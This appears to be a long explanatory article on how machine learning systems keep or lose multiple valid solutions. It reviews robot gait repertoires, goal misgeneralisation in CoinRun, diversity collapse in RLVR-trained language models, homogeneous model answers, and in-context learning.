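The tests of LEEP used Procgen, a collection of simple video games with randomly generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game and then played levels from the full range. With four policies, LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on three games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it on the fourth, BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, a decline that LEEP avoided.

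An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO on Maze, so part of the gain came from using several policies. But that ensemble did not match LEEP, and neither did a version that used the plain average. The evidence covers four games, which Ghosh and colleagues picked because earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores on them. LEEP also chooses actions from the current image alone. In the guessing game, the best such policy would need 2.9 guesses rather than 1.7.

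### Several good ways to do one task

LEEP estimates its uncertainty from many training levels, but a robot may have only one training environment, and something in it may later change. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a forest with several paths through it. An agent that has learned only the shortest path fails if a tree falls across it, while one that has also learned longer paths can switch to one of those.

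Their method, SMERL (Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning), trains one network to follow several policies. An extra input $z$ selects the policy and stays fixed for a whole episode. The objective is

$$\max\; I(\tau;z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\pi_z)\ge R(\pi^*)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } z$$

$I(\tau;z)$ is the mutual information between the policy's number $z$ and the agent's path $\tau$, so it is high when the path reveals which policy produced it. $R(\pi_z)$ is the total reward of policy $z$, and $R(\pi^*)$ is the best possible total reward. The constraint keeps the method from learning policies that differ from one another but earn little reward.

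In practice, a second network, called the discriminator, estimates which policy is in use from each state the agent visits. The agent earns a bonus of $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$, where $q(z\mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator gives to the right policy and $p(z)$ is the probability of picking that policy by chance. With five equally likely policies, the bonus is zero if the discriminator gives them all the same probability and $\ln 5\approx1.61$ if it gives the right one a probability of 1. The agent gets the bonus only in episodes with near-optimal reward, defined in the main experiments as within 10 per cent of what an ordinary agent had achieved.

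Kumar and colleagues used SMERL to train three simulated robots without any disturbance, then tested them with an obstacle in the way, a push on one joint, or some motors switched off. SMERL tried each of its five policies for one episode and kept the one with the highest reward. It did at least as well as ordinary training with one policy or with five on all three robots and all three disturbances. Every method failed on most tests when the disturbance was large.

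The table shows the total reward of each SMERL policy on one of the robots, a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, when something pushes one of its joints. Values closer to zero are better, and all come from a single training run.

| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
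| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best without a push but the second worst at a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst without a push but by far the best at 500, so a developer who kept only the policy with the highest training reward would have discarded Policy 3. At 900, all five did badly, so none was worth switching to.

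### A damaged robot with a map of gaits

Six years earlier, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, had tried a much larger repertoire on a real six-legged robot. They wanted the robot to keep walking after unforeseen damage without first diagnosing it.

Before the robot went into use, an algorithm called MAP-Elites filled a map with different ways of walking. The map has six dimensions, each giving the share of time that one leg touches the ground. With five possible values for each leg, it has $5^6=15{,}625$ cells. MAP-Elites starts with random gaits, simulates each one and files it in the cell that matches how it uses its legs. It then repeatedly copies a stored gait, changes the copy at random, simulates it and stores it if the matching cell is empty or holds a slower gait. Methods that look for the best solution of each kind are called quality-diversity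 search. The finished map held about 13,000 gaits.

When a damaged robot slows down, it tries the gait with the best predicted speed. It then corrects its predictions for other gaits according to how similar they are to the one it tried. Ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for gait $x$ after one test of gait $\chi$ is

$$\mu(x)=P(x)+k(x,\chi)\,\big(v-P(\chi)\big)$$

where $P$ is the speed in simulation, $v$ is the measured speed and $k$ is a similarity between 0 and 1. Suppose that the simulation predicted 0.30 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05. A similar gait ($k=0.8$) with a prediction of 0.28 drops to 0.08, while an unrelated one stays at 0.25 and becomes a better candidate. One failed test can therefore rule out a whole family of gaits that depend on the broken leg. The choice of the next test also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain.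 The search ends when a gait reaches at least 90 per cent of the best speed that the robot still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran this 240 times on the real robot. The table compares the median speed, in metres per second, with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
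| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and 8 trials, and the middle 90 per cent took between 24 and 134 seconds. A robotic arm with broken joints recovered from all 14 kinds of damage in less than two minutes, usually in under 30 seconds. This speed depended on the map. Without it, a standard search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no gait that worked.

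### What a repertoire costs

Building one map for the six-legged robot took 40 million simulated gaits and about two weeks on a single computer. This only has to be done once per robot design, but it requires a simulator and a choice of which differences between gaits to record. Training SMERL takes about as long as training an ordinary agent, plus one ordinary training run to find out what reward is achievable. However, SMERL accepts policies slightly worse than the best one, and it has to try each policy after every change. Kumar and colleagues did not count these trials in the final score, although a fall during a trial could break a real robot.

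At least one of the stored solutions must also still work after the change. SMERL's guarantee covers only changes where the policy that is best afterwards was already nearly the best in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that a related map-based method relies on some of the intact robot's good gaits still working after the damage, which is true mainly of complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots.

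A single policy is enough if it suits every situation. When Kumar and colleagues put obstacles in front of HalfCheetah, policy 5 performed best of their five policies at every height they reported, so the other four added nothing. They also tested RARL, which trains one policy against an opponent that pushes the robot. Its policy resisted pushes and motor failures better than one ordinarily trained policy, but it took five times as many training steps and did worse with obstacles. Training on disturbances helps a policy handle them, but someone has to anticipate which disturbances to include.

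A single policy with memory can also do what a repertoire of policies does. In the guessing game, an agent could store three fixed policies, one for each label, and move to the next after each wrong guess. It would need 1.7 guesses on average, the same as the eliminating agent. If it could change policy only between episodes, as SMERL does, it would lose all 20 points after a wrong first choice. The score here depends on how soon the agent can switch, and storing separate policies has no advantage in itself. Kumar and colleagues did not compare SMERL with a policy trained to adapt from memory. However, such training normally requires many different environments, and SMERL is designed for cases where there is only one.

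### Reaching the coin or going right

Some agents fail in a new situation even though a single rule would have worked in both the old situation and the new one. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the far right. In training, an agent that follows the rule "go right" therefore earns the same reward as one that follows "reach the coin".

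*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the intended one. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the agent need not represent any goal internally.

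The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so comparing runs would not have revealed the problem. "Go right" also describes it better than "go to the wall where the coin usually is". When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, agents went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where they reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

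In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often the agent got the coin on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The standard agent got it in 59.1 per cent of levels. A scripted player that kept moving and jumping to the right got it in 55.5 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. Most of the standard agent's successes were therefore probably accidents. In one example, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

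When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often at test time, and more random placement helped further. In those levels, an agent that only goes right can miss its reward, so the two rules no longer fit equally well. A weaker kind of variation helped less in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The researchers gradually enlarged the corner region in which the cheese could appear, but the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

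A CoinRun agent does not need a repertoire as the damaged robot does, because "reach the coin" works on every level. The standard agent simply learned the wrong one of two rules, as in the example of cows and grass. Armstrong and colleagues therefore used a method like DivDis. Their algorithm used 50 new levels without rewards to form two hypotheses about what had earned the reward. An agent that pursued the average of both got the coin in 65.4 per cent of levels, and one trained on the hypothesis that a person picked got it in 71.7 per cent. The company that published these results owns the algorithm. The 71.7 per cent agent also practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, and the standard agent did not, so some of the gain may come from that practice.

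An agent can also persist with a rule despite clear evidence that the rule is failing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, it could follow an expert that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the guide and receiving penalties, although its inputs included its own past rewards. The eliminating agent in the guessing game uses this kind of information, but copying the expert had worked so well in training that this agent had little reason to learn to use it.

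## Language models trained towards one answer where many are correct

Many maths problems have several correct solutions, and a request for a poem has no single right answer. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further to give useful answers. One common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Every correct solution earns the same reward, so RLVR is a good test of the claim that training reduces several correct answers to one.

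### What a penalty for leaving the base model should do

RLVR often includes the KL penalty described earlier, here for moving away from the base model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$, $R(y)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

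The solution is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $R(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, credit the result to Korbak and colleagues (2022).

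Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and $\beta=0.5$. A correct response gets a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by $e^2\approx7.39$ before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Response | Base model | Reward | Before scaling | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| Solution B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Wrong answers | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

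A and B both become about twice as likely and keep their ratio of 3 to 1. A weaker penalty makes wrong answers even less likely but leaves the ratio unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal probabilities are almost exactly 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. If B disappears in practice, the cause must be the training procedure or a weak or absent penalty.

A weak penalty does little to stop the model from dropping B. Among models that are always right, dropping B increases the divergence by $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx0.29$. At $\beta=0.01$, this lowers the objective by 0.003, as much as a fall of 0.3 percentage points in the success rate would. With no penalty, dropping B doesn't lower the objective at all, as in the example of the car at the obstacle.

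### How limited sampling breaks the tie

Li and colleagues simulated this kind of training with a model that chose among 300 possible responses. Two groups of 20 responses were correct, and each group began with a total probability of about 48 per cent. At each step the model drew 8, 16 or 32 responses, and training updated the probabilities according to the rewards. The two groups' total probabilities diverged, generally by more when the model drew fewer responses. With infinitely many draws per step, they would have stayed equal.

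The first imbalance arises when one of two equally likely groups supplies more of the sampled responses by chance. Its lead then grows as Sinha and colleagues' equation describes.

Li and colleagues then ran 900 simulations with weak penalties ($\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.05), some with groups of unequal size. In 832, one group became so rare that each step drew fewer than one of its responses on average. Only 2.6 per cent of these groups recovered within the next 200 steps, because training cannot reinforce a response that the model never draws. In real networks, unlike in the simulation, responses share weights, so reinforcing one solution can also make a similar one more likely.

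### Success in one attempt and in many

Researchers usually measure the effect of RLVR with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ each time, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Suppose that a benchmark has two problems and a base model solves each with probability 0.1. A trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and the second never. Training has raised pass@1 from 0.10 to 0.45, but it has lowered pass@64 from 0.999 to 0.50. The trained model is better for up to six attempts, and the base model is better for seven or more.

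Pass@k measures whether at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct, not how many different correct solutions the model can produce. A model that always gives correct solution A has a pass@k of 1 on that problem, even if it can no longer produce another correct solution, B. Pass@k drops sharply only when every correct solution to some problems becomes very rare, so a large drop is evidence that the model now rarely solves those problems, as well as that its solutions have become less varied.

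### Whether RLVR extends the base model's reach

RLVR often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large $k$. In 2025, Yue and colleagues took this decline as evidence that RLVR does not extend reasoning beyond what the base model can do. On this view, training makes a model more reliable at giving answers it could already find with enough attempts.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the average declines but dispute the conclusion, because a model can learn to solve new problems while its average falls if it loses more problems than it gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for diverging from the base model.

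Their explanation is that most of the training goes to problems that can barely raise pass@k any further. A small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much, which is close to zero unless $p$ is very small. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, so that $p$ is about 1/8, pass@256 is already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. A single success may also be luck on a much harder problem. Even when Chen and colleagues allow for this by averaging over the possible values of $p$, training on a problem with no successes can raise pass@k about 32 times as much as training on a problem with one.

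They tested the explanation in two ways. First, they tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Second, they trained only on problems with no success in the current eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training only on problems with more successes could lower it. The unsolved problems provided no correct answers to reinforce, so training on them could only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other attempts.

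Chen and colleagues turned this into a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives the most weight to problems the model has not yet solved and none to those it usually solves. The table compares pass@256, in per cent, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Base model | Basic RLVR | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
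| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

BBG also raised pass@1 on all four benchmarks, by 2.5 to 12.7 percentage points. But on the first three it preserved the base model's reach without noticeably extending it, and the gain on AIME 2025 was only three of 30 problems. Basic RLVR ended below the base model on every benchmark, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

The experiments therefore show that a falling average does not rule out new abilities, but they do not show that the new abilities are large. The base model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems already. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average would still fail 256 attempts in a row about 60 per cent of the time.

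Stopping training early would probably have avoided much of the decline while keeping nearly all of the gain in single-attempt accuracy. On the two intermediate benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, training from the 5th to the 20th pass over the data raised average pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

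### Starting a solution and completing it

A model can lose a solution because it no longer starts it or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these causes using Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as either 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so they could measure coverage, the share of all solutions that a model finds in 320 attempts.

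They studied two 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They trained one themselves with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. For the other, they used public checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a run with GRPO, which compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at it. They tested the first model on 150 problems and the second on 135, none of which appeared in training.

| Model and training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
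|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

In the PPO run, training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. The final model still had slightly higher coverage than the base model and solved more problems in 256 attempts, although the base model's scores were low partly because fewer than 3 per cent of its answers had the right format.

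The narrowing after step 50 reduced the model's accuracy on new problems when it was allowed many attempts. At step 275, the model solved only 64 per cent of the problems it had solved at step 50, and none that it had missed then. For 33 of the lost problems, even 2,048 attempts did not produce a solution. Variety also fell on the 58 problems solved at both steps, with coverage dropping from 0.564 to 0.286.

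To find out where solutions were lost, Zhou and Li grouped them by opening, meaning the first number and the operator after it. Both solutions above have the opening "4 ×". The probability of solving a problem through opening $b$ is

$$P(\text{solve through } b)=P(\text{start with } b)\times P(\text{finish correctly}\mid b)$$

In 1,530 listed solutions, each token (a word or part of a word) up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average under the PPO model between steps 25 and 275. Later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely.

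They then supplied the opening themselves, for example by beginning the model's answer with "Let me try: 4 ×". At step 275, this raised the share of attempts that reached a solution with that opening from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. With the same help at step 50, the share was 11.3 per cent, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it now rarely started. The researchers found 28 openings that had appeared at step 50 but not once in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the model completed 53 per cent of attempts at step 275, compared with 48 per cent at step 50.

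"Open inside" is a relative description, since nearly four in five attempts with a supplied opening still failed across all the problems. It still explains which remedies worked. Asking the model for a different method barely changed coverage. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, raised coverage from 0.111 to 0.127 but slightly lowered pass@1. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 into the later layers of the final model raised coverage to 0.152 without lowering pass@1.

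On ordinary maths benchmarks, the narrowing that Zhou and Li measured mostly reduced the variety of solutions. RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 from 0.379 to 0.510 and cut the entropy of its first calculation, a measure of how varied its openings were, by 30 per cent. Pass@64 barely changed, from 0.754 to 0.760. On one problem about baking cookies, the base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers, but the trained model never did so in 64 attempts. Both models could solve the problem, so this difference would not matter to a user who wanted only the number.

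RLVR does not always narrow the openings this much. OLMo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model, had gone through two other stages of training before RLVR. RLVR then raised its pass@64 from 0.784 to 0.828 and only slightly reduced the variety of its first calculations. Zhou and Li did not vary those earlier stages while holding everything else fixed, so the comparison does not show which difference between the models explains why OLMo 3 narrowed less.

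### Counting distinct correct solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called MODEBENCH for measuring variety in more than one task. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is, so a change of wording does not count as a new solution. The table lists the five tasks in their easiest version.

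| Task | What makes a solution different | Mean number of known solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that connected points differ | The colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown | The calculation | 4.5 |
| Write a function that returns a factor of each given number | The factors returned | 229.4 |
| Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The intermediate equations | 5.0 |
| Choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

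If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, diversity is the probability that two correct answers differ:

$$1-\sum_c q_c^2$$

If a model's correct answers use solutions A and B in the ratio 3 to 1, the probability that two of them, drawn independently, use different solutions is $1-0.75^2-0.25^2=0.375$. This probability would fall to 0 if training removed B, regardless of how often the model was right.

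d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each task with three RLVR methods and five random seeds. Diversity on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. On the factor task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, the number was as low as 22.

The researchers also tested seven commercial and openly available models from large developers, without training them. On the 128 harder graph problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 attempts right, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Making more attempts helped little. On the factor task, 512 attempts found less than 2 per cent of the possible solutions. The researchers could not compare the models before and after RLVR, so these results don't show that it caused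 the concentration. The models had lost no accuracy, so a user who needed only one valid colouring would not notice a problem.

### Replaying earlier solutions

RLVR reinforces only the solutions in the current sample, so d'Aliberti and colleagues added a memory that stores one example of each solution when the model first finds it for a training problem. Later training steps raise the probability of the stored examples, giving each solution the same weight regardless of how often the model found it.

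Adding replay to MaxRL, an RLVR method, raised pass@8 on new problems by 13 to 31 percentage points and diversity by 0.05 to 0.30 across three model sizes from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models with and without replay made the same number of new attempts, but replay needed extra computation for the stored examples.

The gain in accuracy probably comes more from replaying past successes than from variety itself. When the researchers replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, accuracy across the tasks was about the same as with equal replay, but diversity was lower. A test with a 7-billion-parameter model, using a single seed per task, also suggests this. On the equation task, pass@8 fell from 0.227 to zero during training with ordinary MaxRL, but reached 0.744 with replay. Diversity with replay was only 0.017, so the model kept its ability to solve the problems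 but not many ways of solving them.

One correct answer is enough while the task stays the same, but variety did help when the task changed. The researchers took eight answers from each model, then removed an option, such as one of the colours or ingredients. The answers from models trained with replay were more likely to include one that still worked, much as a robot with several gaits is more likely to have one that suits a damaged leg.

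A penalty for diverging from the base model can preserve only the variety that the base model already has, while replay can also preserve solutions discovered during training. In a comparison on a small model, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity lowered accuracy on average across three tasks. But the penalty did better than replay on the factor and snack tasks, where the base model already had a wide range of solutions.

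Li and colleagues tested another form of replay on standard maths problems. Before training, they collected varied correct solutions from the base model. During training, they replayed a solution only if the model had become less likely to produce it than at the start. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, average pass@8 on six benchmarks was 44.2 per cent before training, 45.4 after ordinary GRPO and 46.9 with replay. Pass@1 was almost the same with and without replay. The gain from replay was much smaller than on MODEBENCH, whose tasks d'Aliberti and colleagues designed to have many solutions.

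### Open-ended questions

A model that gives the same answer every time it is asked for a metaphor or a slogan is not wrong for repeating itself, but it can be less useful to a person who wants new ideas. Comparing several models may not help if they all suggest the same thing.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 and sampled 50 answers to each from every model, reporting 25 models in detail. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turned each one into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor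 about time, most of their answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answered different questions. Two original slogans for the same phone case would share a subject and probably some words, so they would probably score higher. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a reanalysis by Schaeffer and colleagues in which 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of genuinely different answers crossed the similarity threshold. Some of the effect remained under their stricter test, so the objection makes the original result smaller but does not overturn it.

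Parikh avoided the problem by asking for single words, which a program can compare exactly. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Oak made up 95 per cent of the trees named. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one word accounted for at least 80 per cent of the answers. When the prompt was to pick any word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

Some answers are more familiar than others, so Parikh compared the models with people rather than with an even spread, using published data in which people listed examples of 20 of the same categories. The most common first answer accounted for 36 per cent of responses among people and 69 per cent among models, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. For trees, only 31 per cent of people said oak first. The comparison is approximate because the people were American undergraduates from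 around 2004 and listed several examples instead of giving one. Word frequency in ordinary text does not explain the models' preferences either. If the models had chosen among the same answers according to word frequency, the most common answers would have accounted for 12 per cent of responses on average, instead of 63 per cent.

Models that avoided the most common answer often gave the same alternative. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different ones, three times as many as when asked for "a fruit", but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. The request mainly shifted the models to another small set of common answers.

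### Which stage of training causes convergence

Many models go through three more stages of training after the base model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning comes last. Parikh tested public checkpoints from three series of models. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

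| Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23 | 54 | 58 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25 | 37 | 43 | 42 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

All three changed most during supervised fine-tuning, partly because the base models were still learning to answer questions at all. To separate this ability from their preferences, Parikh compared the probabilities that each model gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance, and fine-tuning did not raise that share. So the preference for the most common answer seems to come from the original training on text, and fine-tuning makes the models give that answer more consistently.

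Other studies disagree about which stage of training is responsible. According to Parikh, work by Fortier and colleagues and by Samanta and colleagues supports his account, whereas Liu attributes growing repetition within a model mainly to preference training. The studies measured different things, and a one-word answer may reveal less about the later stages than an essay or a proof would.

Fine-tuning does not have to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown with one, two, four or eight solutions per training problem. Coverage of the solutions to new problems rose from 0.471 with one solution to 0.766 with eight. As with the radiologists' masks, the range of answers the model learned depended on whether the training data kept more than one.

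Narrowing can also accompany better performance. Parikh cites a study by Kirk and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer, made a model's outputs less varied and improved its generalisation. A base model's varied outputs include wrong, irrelevant and badly formatted answers, which later training is partly meant to remove.

### Variety in a million poems

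A small sample cannot show whether a model has lost an answer or only gives it rarely. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) therefore generated about 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write the requests, so the results would not depend on one wording.

The poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush". But the models also had large vocabularies that they seldom used. Each model rhymed between 3,794 and 6,929 different words, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart. The most common 1 per cent of its rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50 per cent of all its rhymes. The figure was 12 per cent in 1,442 poems by people, but the samples differ in size,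 so the comparison is rough.

Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied poems but avoid doing so. Their data supports the first part well, because rare words and rhymes appeared without any special request for originality. It does not show that a model could produce all this variety for one request, since some of the rare words probably appeared because the poems covered a range of subjects. The researchers also did not test the base versions of these models, so they could not measure how much of the repetition came from later training.

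The Countdown results are stronger evidence that some missing solutions are recoverable, because the problem stayed the same. But Zhou and Li had to supply the missing opening, which they could do only because a program had already solved the problem.

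## One network that holds several solutions and picks by context

A language model can translate a sentence for one user and sort product reviews for the next without any change to its weights. If a prompt contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model can often continue the pattern, an ability called in-context learning. This ability is the strongest objection to the claim that a fixed solution fails when the context calls for a different one. Training fixes the weights, but the rule they apply to the last item in a prompt depends on what comes before it.

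### Weighting rules by the examples

One account of in-context learning treats it as Bayes' rule applied to the prompt. Suppose that rules A and B are equally likely at first, and that each example in the prompt has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. After one example, the probability of A is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

Each further example triples the odds in favour of A, so A's probability rises to 0.90 after two examples and 0.96 after three. The prediction is a Bayesian model average of the two rules, with the prompt as the evidence.

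The starting odds matter too. If training had made B nine times as likely as A, two examples would only make the two rules equally likely. An example that is equally probable under both rules does not change the odds, so even after a hundred such examples, the choice would depend only on the odds set by training.

### From a pool of tasks to new ones

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested whether a transformer can learn rules beyond those it was trained on. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. An example paired an input $x$, also eight numbers, with the value $y=w\cdot x$ plus some noise. The transformer had to predict the $y$ for each $x$ from up to 15 earlier examples in the prompt. Every training prompt used a task from a fixed pool, and the researchers varied the size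 of the pool.

They could calculate the best possible predictions under two assumptions. If the task must come from the pool, the best estimate of $w$ is a weighted average of the pool's tasks:

$$\hat w=\sum_i p_i w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\,(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2=0.25$ is the variance of the noise, so each extra unit of squared error divides a task's weight by $e^2\approx7.4$. If the task can be any list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, the best method is ridge regression, which fits $w$ directly to the examples while keeping its entries small. The pool method is better on tasks from the pool but does badly on new ones, because it can only blend old tasks.

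With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the pool method and did poorly on new tasks. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two tasks from the pool.

Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the effect of further training. Training on more prompts from the same pool made the transformer more like the pool method below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. A pool of that size is still too sparse for the pool method to do well on new tasks, so the transformer's success on them does not come from having a close match for each one in the pool. The transformer's training loss was also slightly higher than the pool method's would have been.

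The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complicated. It was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$ tasks for lists of 8, 16 and 32 numbers, while the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length of the list.

This is good evidence that a network with one fixed set of weights can apply far more rules than it was trained on. But the new tasks were all linear and differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients, so the experiment doesn't show that the same transformer could infer a curve.

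### Strategies that appear and fade

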